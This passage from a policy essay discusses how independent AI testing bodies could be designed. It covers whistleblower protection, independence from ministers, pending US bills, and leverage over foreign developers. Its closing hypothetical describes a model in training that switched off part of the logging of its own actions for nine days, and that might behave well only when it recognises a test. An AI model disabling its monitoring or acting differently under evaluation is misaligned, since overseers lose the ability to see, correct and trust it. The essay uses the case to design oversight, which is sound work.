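Whistleblowers supply facts that neither the regulator nor the group would otherwise have. Industry insiders told the FDA more about nicotine than its chemists could find, and two of the FAA's own inspectors exposed the missed checks at Southwest. These are cases where somebody did speak up, so they are little help in estimating how often people keep quiet. The dismissals at OpenAI probably made its employees more cautious, and legal protection would have to be strong to reverse that.

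House Republicans have introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board could not enforce rules, and nobody would face liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. As with NASA's reporting system, people might tell the board more because it couldn't punish them. But it would investigate only after an incident, and only if a majority of its members voted to do so.

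Full tripartism, in which campaign groups see everything the regulator sees, is hard to defend for AI. A leaked vulnerability could help attackers, a leaked design could help a competitor, and developers would tell testers less if campaigners heard everything. A limited version would let a few security-cleared representatives of these groups read the body's files on its premises, including redactions and refusals, but not handle the models. They would miss some technical mistakes, but they would notice if the body stopped publishing.

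### Distance from ministers and industrial promotion

Official inquiries provide most of the evidence for separating oversight from promotion. Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the authority that replaced it has since refused to let a reactor restart. Inquiries mostly study failures, so they can't show how often a ministry that promotes an industry also oversees it well. The history of the Building Research Establishment (BRE) shows that leaving government isn't enough to make a body independent, because after privatisation it depended on the manufacturers whose products it tested.

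A government could give a public testing body some independence from ministers by fixing its budget for several years, appointing its director for a set term, and requiring ministers to put any instructions in writing and publish them. Britain does something like this with its National Audit Office, whose head is an officer of the House of Commons, not of the government.

In the United States, it has become harder for Congress to make an agency independent of the president. Thomas writes that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. He therefore proposes an independent private body modelled on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. All frontier developers would have to belong to the AI body. A levy on companies that sell computing power would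 fund it, so no single developer could threaten its budget. CAISI's model testers would form the core of the public agency supervising it.

Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three seats, and only the board could remove them. But a new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independents. Thomas argues that this would produce independent members whom the industry respects. The arrangement would protect the board from the White House, but it would also let developers block any candidate they expected to be tough, which is a serious drawback.

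Congress has been working on a more modest step, giving the existing centre a statutory basis. In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes as putting the centre into law. By mid-October, the press had reported no further progress.

| Proposal in Congress | Date in 2026 | What it would do |
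|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Introduced in February | Put the centre into law and develop voluntary standards |
| H.R. 9363, Obernolte's bill (House) | Approved in committee in June | Put the centre into law, with $20 million a year |
| Great American AI Act (House draft) | Published in June | Put the centre into law, with $100 million a year, and make large developers report critical safety incidents |
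| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Published in October | Set out principles that include a federal testing role |

Details of the two bills and the draft come from MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* and two FedScoop articles, a report on Kratsios and *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) covers the framework.

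None of the reported provisions would require a developer to hand over a model. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but the White House could still withhold a report unless the statute prohibited it. The Great American AI Act would also stop states from regulating how companies develop frontier models, so the public might lose some of the reporting that California now requires.

Funding is less controversial. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year, and Kratsios agreed in July that it needs more funding. But Kratsios had told Congress in January that the centre should focus on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, so extra money might not all go to testing.

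Elected governments can fairly expect to control public bodies. Ministers would still decide what the testing body is for and how much it can spend, and they could overrule its advice, but they couldn't change its findings. The bigger practical problem with independence is that a body distant from ministers may struggle to get their attention, and they may feel little need to defend its budget.

### When the developers are abroad

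A country without leading developers can pass a law that demands access, but its main threat against developers that refuse is to close its market. If a developer earned 4 per cent of its revenue there and expected the law to cost it the equivalent of 5 per cent, through delays and the risk of leaks, it would do better to leave. The country's companies and the officials who use the model to defend government systems would then lose it.

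Foreign governments can also overrule the developer, as the United States did with its export order in June. A developer that sells a model only to American partners has no foreign market to lose. For testing before release, this objection is largely right about any single medium-sized country.

Countries have more leverage over a developer when they act together. If five countries like the one above adopted the same law and accepted one joint test, leaving would cost the developer 20 per cent of its revenue, while complying might still cost about 5 per cent. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* suggests that a well-designed British law could influence what developers do elsewhere, which it calls a "London Effect". That seems optimistic for rules that developers dislike, but it may work for a standard test that saves them trouble.

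Thomas points to a long-term plan from Google in which each country tests its own companies' models and recognises other countries' approvals. A country without developers would then depend on American testers who have stopped publishing, so it should at least insist on seeing their full results. In the meantime, it needs no foreign company's consent to publish refusals, protect whistleblowers and keep its testers separate from its investment ministry.

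### An engineer's phone call

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer phones an official she knows at a testing body. She says that during training, a model learned to switch off part of the system that records its actions, and ran that way for nine days. Her team then continued from an earlier copy of the model. Nobody wrote an incident report, and the release is ten weeks away.

Under a purely voluntary system, the official doesn't have to record the call. He would like to ask the developer about the nine days, but only a dozen people know about them, so a precise question could get the engineer fired. Instead, he asks whether there have been any problems with monitoring. The developer's liaison says the team fixed a minor logging fault, which may be all the liaison knows.

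The official then asks for the records and the copy of the model from those nine days. The developer says both are confidential and offers a briefing, which he accepts. Three weeks before the release, his team gets the finished model and looks for the behaviour but doesn't find it. Either the retraining worked or the model behaves well when it recognises a test.

They truthfully report that they found no evidence of interference with monitoring, but they leave out the call and the refused records because mentioning them might expose the engineer and annoy a developer whose next model is due in four months. The call may still have done some good if the official's question made somebody at the company look again, but readers of the report wouldn't know that.

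With all six measures in place, the engineer can call a confidential office that is separate from the testers and can't fine anyone. Its staff write down what she says, remove her name and pass the rest to the testers. They keep her call out of the public log of contacts because an entry could identify her, but a public-interest representative can check that the testers followed up on her report.

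The testers then ask every developer to list each time in the past six months that the monitoring of a model in training failed for more than an hour. This takes longer than a phone call, but it helps to hide the source. The developer knows that an incomplete answer can lead to a fine and that somebody may already have talked to the testers. If it reports the nine days, the testers can discuss them informally with its engineers without using a legal power. If it leaves them out, the testers demand the monitoring records and the saved copy of the model.

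Two testers examine the saved copy, one who has followed this developer for three years and one who arrived this year. An outside team that the developer neither chose nor pays repeats the main test. If the engineer was mistaken, these tests should clear the developer without a rumour reaching the press. If she was right, the body tells the developer at once and publishes its findings within 60 days. The minister can read the report but can't change it, and the report marks where the developer has had technical details removed.

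This could still go wrong. The engineer might not trust the confidential office enough to call it. The records might be missing for the days that matter because the model had switched off logging. The demand might take longer than ten weeks, and the testers would then need an emergency power to delay the release, or would have to announce on launch day that their inquiry was still open. If the developer is abroad and its government forbids it to answer, the testers would have only the engineer's account, though they could publish the refusal.
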